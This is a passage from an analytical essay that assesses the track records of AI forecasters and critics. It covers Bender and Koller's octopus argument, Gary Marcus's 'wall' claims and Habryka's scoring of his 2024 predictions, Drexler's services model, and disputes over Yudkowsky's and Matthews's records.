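The other examples are harder to score. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought that only the arithmetic claim had clearly failed. Whether the octopus should be able to handle the catapult example depends on how much the islanders had said about devices earlier. Another commenter replied that researchers had since connected text-trained models to images and robots with surprisingly little extra training, which suggests that the models had learned something about physical objects from text. That is evidence against the argument's broader point, though the extra training also gave the models a link to the world outside text.

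The bear question is also flawed, because Bender and Koller didn't say what a correct answer would be, so an outcome rater would have nothing to check a model's reply against. The same critic noted that North America has two main kinds of dangerous bear, and that the standard advice is to fight back if attacked by one and play dead if attacked by the other.

In these examples, critics have also attributed the failures to the wrong paper. The discussion began when someone said that the "stochastic parrots" paper, which Bender co-wrote the following year, had made many falsifiable claims that quickly proved false. A reader searched that paper, found hardly any such claims, and traced the one about arithmetic to the appendix of the 2020 paper.

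Course material in which a student asks about ChatGPT includes slides of Bender and Koller's talk, so Bender was still teaching the argument after the chatbot's release. She was entitled to, since the thesis about meaning doesn't depend on whether models can do the sums. But the appendix shows that in 2020 she and Koller expected the lack of meaning to have visible consequences, and one of those consequences has clearly not appeared so far.

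### Gary Marcus and the wall

The title of Marcus's March 2022 essay, "Deep learning is hitting a wall", is a categorical claim. In the text, he wrote more cautiously that the field *may* be approaching diminishing returns from larger models. He also recommended combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by rules.

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, he told Fortune that it was "underwhelming", and that this shouldn't have surprised anyone who had followed his argument in 2022. He complained that OpenAI had sold it as human-level general intelligence and that it fell short. This is good evidence that the publicity was exaggerated, but poor evidence for a wall, because a model can be much better than its predecessors and still disappoint people who were promised more.

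The claim has also become narrower. According to the list of articles on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, he wrote in February 2025 that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Someone could believe that and still expect rapid progress from deep learning with better algorithms, which is roughly what happened. Kaplan's finding that algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains fits the narrow claim but doesn't support the broad one, since the better algorithms mostly train neural networks. Supporters can fairly add that models now write code and use proof checkers, both of which manipulate symbols, and that Marcus had asked for hybrids of this general kind.

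Gary Marcus often supports his argument with lists of questions that the latest model gets wrong. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* follows several of them. In January 2020 he listed easy problems that defeated GPT-2, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and GPT-4 could solve most of those. Like Dreyfus on chess in 1965, Marcus was right about the programs he was criticizing. But he used their failures as evidence for a limit of the method, and that inference became weaker each time a new model solved most of the old list. A later list was wrong even about what models could do at the time, because he had tested the free version of ChatGPT and a better model could already do the tasks.

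Marcus also makes explicit forecasts, and gave himself seven out of seven for 2024. When he asked Habryka for a critique, Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which version looked more correct in retrospect. For example, the opposite of "7–10 models" is fewer than seven or more than ten, and the opposite of "modest" adoption is almost none or some of the fastest in US history.

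| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | There were more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Models trained to reason were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies undercut one another |
| Very little moat (protection from competitors) for anyone | 0.8 | Ambiguous, but the leading companies all kept their places |
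| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Models still made things up |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was extremely rapid |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 0.1 | Profits were large, and few companies made them |

The total is 3.25. Habryka thought that 4 was defensible, and that 5 would be a serious stretch.

Writing down the opposite is useful for revealing how much a vague word covers, but it doesn't settle which reading to use, as the second row shows. Marcus complained that he got no credit for saying GPT-5 wasn't imminent when nearly everybody thought it was. The record partly supports him. In January 2024 a prediction market gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of arriving within the year. If we read Marcus as 80% confident that it wouldn't, he beats the market by log₂(0.8/0.24), or about 1.7 bits.

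But the prediction's main claim was "no massive advance", and GPT-5 was only an example in brackets. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models that year, and progress on Epoch AI's index sped up. In 2025, several commenters doubted that reasoning models mattered much, a view that was easier to hold then than it is now. Since one half of the prediction could come true without the other, it should have had two rows, one marked right and one marked wrong.

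Marcus said that people had been surprised when he predicted as many as seven models. A commenter answered that people in Habryka's circle had expected dozens since mid-2023, based on how many chips Nvidia planned to make. An informed baseline should take those production plans into account, and against that baseline this prediction counts against him. His predictions about price wars and hallucinations came true, but scoring them fairly requires knowing how many people had expected anything else.

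Habryka seems to have read Marcus's prediction of modest profits unfairly. He counted Nvidia's earnings, and Marcus accused him of inventing his own definition. A commenter who mostly defended Habryka's scoring agreed with Marcus here, because Marcus had clearly not meant the companies that supply the AI developers. The prediction still looks doubtful on Marcus's own reading, since by Habryka's account the leading laboratories were spending more than they earned.

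Marcus told Habryka that he would respond in more detail to a balanced investigation of his predictions over many years. In March 2026 davegoldblatt published something closer to that, the set of 2,218 claims from Marcus's posts. Claude and ChatGPT each scored the claims, and the project then reconciled their verdicts. In the reconciled verdicts, Marcus was more often right than wrong where the evidence could be checked, and most accurate on specific technical points. On the forum Hacker News, where davegoldblatt shared the project, one commenter looked forward to Marcus's rebuttal and another asked why he would need one.

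Using every post avoids the worst selection problem, which affects both Marcus's seven predictions and the lists of his mistakes. But the posts begin in May 2022, so they don't include the essay about the wall. A statement that a certain model makes a certain mistake is a report, and a high score on reports is little evidence of skill at forecasting. At nearly five claims per post, many must be repetitions, and a point he made thirty times would count thirty times.

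The scoring isn't blind either, because a model that has read about Marcus may recognise him from the wording of a claim. davegoldblatt doesn't mention any human check of the scores in his summary. It would take little work for people to score 200 randomly chosen claims, which would give the share of correct ones to within about seven percentage points. Until someone does that, the result is little more than a reason to doubt that Marcus is usually wrong.

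Marcus is still making forecasts. On 5 November 2026, he wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped". The next day, after a $2.5 trillion fall in the markets, he offered five predictions. A future scorer should use those five predictions, because a claim that the bubble "may" have popped can't be proved wrong.

### Drexler's retrospective

In "Reframing Superintelligence" (January 2019), Eric Drexler argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. He expected people to develop many services that each did a bounded task, and to automate AI research in the same way, so that AI could become very capable without a single agent in charge.

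In 2023 he reviewed the report and judged that its abstract model fitted the world of language models quite well, although the technology had developed differently than he had anticipated. He deserves credit for volunteering this error, but he chose which parts to revisit and left out some that he considered outside his focus or too broad to summarise.

How accurate the report was depends on how abstractly people read it. If it means only that companies would sell AI services that carry out tasks, it was right, but few people in 2019 would have predicted otherwise. A more specific reading is that general ability would come from specialised services that together covered the range of tasks. Language models count against this, because one model now writes contracts, software and poems.

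The report's most interesting claim is that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling advantage over services. Others had argued before 2019 that agents would win commercially because they are more useful than passive tools. Drexler's claim concerned agents that pursue lasting goals of their own, and on that reading it is still open. The "agents" that companies sell everywhere by 2026 seem to refute it, but most of them carry out a bounded task for a customer and then stop, so they would count as services in his sense. The 2023 retrospective doesn't help settle this, because Drexler wrote it before such products were common.

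### Arguments about whole track records

People also claim that a person's or group's whole record has been vindicated, usually to argue that others should trust that person's or group's next forecast. Jotto999 wrote the 2022 warning about boasting because, in Jotto999's view, Yudkowsky talked as if he had a great forecasting record but had none that anybody could check.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the quotations didn't show Yudkowsky claiming any such record. He agreed that Yudkowsky considered himself a better thinker about AI than most users of the forecasting site Metaculus, but that is a different claim. Jotto999 then crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied". The correction matters because an implied claim depends more on the reader's interpretation than a quoted one does.

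One of the disputed remarks concerned Gato, a DeepMind program from May 2022 that could both use language and play games. When it appeared, forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates for an AI milestone much earlier, and Yudkowsky mocked them for being surprised. Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky had a point, since Gato combined components that DeepMind and others had already published. But David Johnston, who had forecast on that question, said he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to put those particular abilities into a single system. He had forecast 2034 when the site's users as a group forecast 2042, and he moved to 2026 after Gato, partly because he had learned what researchers had chosen to build.

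In the same thread, Paul Christiano thought that Yudkowsky had clearly beaten Hanson on overall optimism about AI, and had also done unusually well on whether progress would come from general methods or from separate engineering for each field. But he denied that Yudkowsky was unambiguously ahead in their debate, partly because a takeover by a handful of people with an AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008. Christiano also chose his examples well. Hanson had once asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in 20 years, and had derived very long timelines from their answers. Christiano started with the oldest answers instead of the most embarrassing ones. The first estimated 5% progress on reasoning by analogy. He tried ten random problems of the kind used in that research on an OpenAI model, and it solved nine.

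A month later Garfinkel, who had complained that the classic arguments about AI risk received too little scrutiny, posted a list of Yudkowsky's failed or overconfident predictions. In one, a young Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field.

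Critics objected that Garfinkel had selected the examples. He agreed, having already called them "cherry-picked" in the post. He later said that they were the first that came to mind, that he would probably have added some successes if he had thought for longer, and that he should have explained how he found them. He also conceded that he had given too little support for his conclusion. A selected list can show that someone has made large, confident mistakes, but not how often, so it can't support a comparison with other researchers whose records nobody has searched.

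One commenter compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that people don't found an organisation and spend years on a school essay. That is a fair answer, because the question is what Yudkowsky believed, and years of work are good evidence of that.

An AI researcher replied that a mixed record comes with working on new problems, and that most people avoid one only by never making a big claim. The researcher added that the community's movement towards Yudkowsky's views was better evidence than anything on the list. Garfinkel answered that originality is different from calibration, since a person can be the first to take a danger seriously and still be wrong about whether its probability is 5% or 99%. He seems right. The movement of opinion is also weak evidence, since people may have been persuaded by Yudkowsky rather than by events.

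Matthews made the most generous recent claim in a retraction he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 April 2026. In 2015 he had attended a conference held by effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, and was dismayed that so many people there were talking about AI. He now credits the people he met there with being open to the idea that AI could prove hugely important and improve quickly.

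That is only a claim about what is possible, but it deserves some credit because so many informed people rejected it. Matthews recalls reasoning that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Neither was happening, and he admits that he overestimated how well such institutions predict.

But being right that AI would matter doesn't make someone right that it is dangerous. A commenter on Matthews's piece accepted that the AI safety community had been right about progress, and even too pessimistic about its speed, but treated what the community had achieved on risk as a separate debate. Matthews similarly says that his mistake was not in failing to adopt the group's exact assessment of the dangers, on which its members disagreed then and still do.

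His examples are open to the same objection as Garfinkel's. He names three people from the 2015 conference, Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, all of whom became prominent in AI. Two of them weren't yet working on AI safety full time. Anyone he met there who based a career on an idea that failed would be much harder to remember. He does mention one failure from a related group, the futurists known as Extropians, whose speculation he cites as forecasting that went badly wrong.

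Matthews also trusts the group more about the future, partly because of its recent forecasts. Aschenbrenner expected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, and the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion. Matthews calls Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's forecasts for 2025 very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Aschenbrenner, though, expected more revenue by mid-2026 than the companies reached. In a group that large, somebody will usually have been close, so a useful comparison would include only forecasters whom Matthews had decided to trust before he saw the results.
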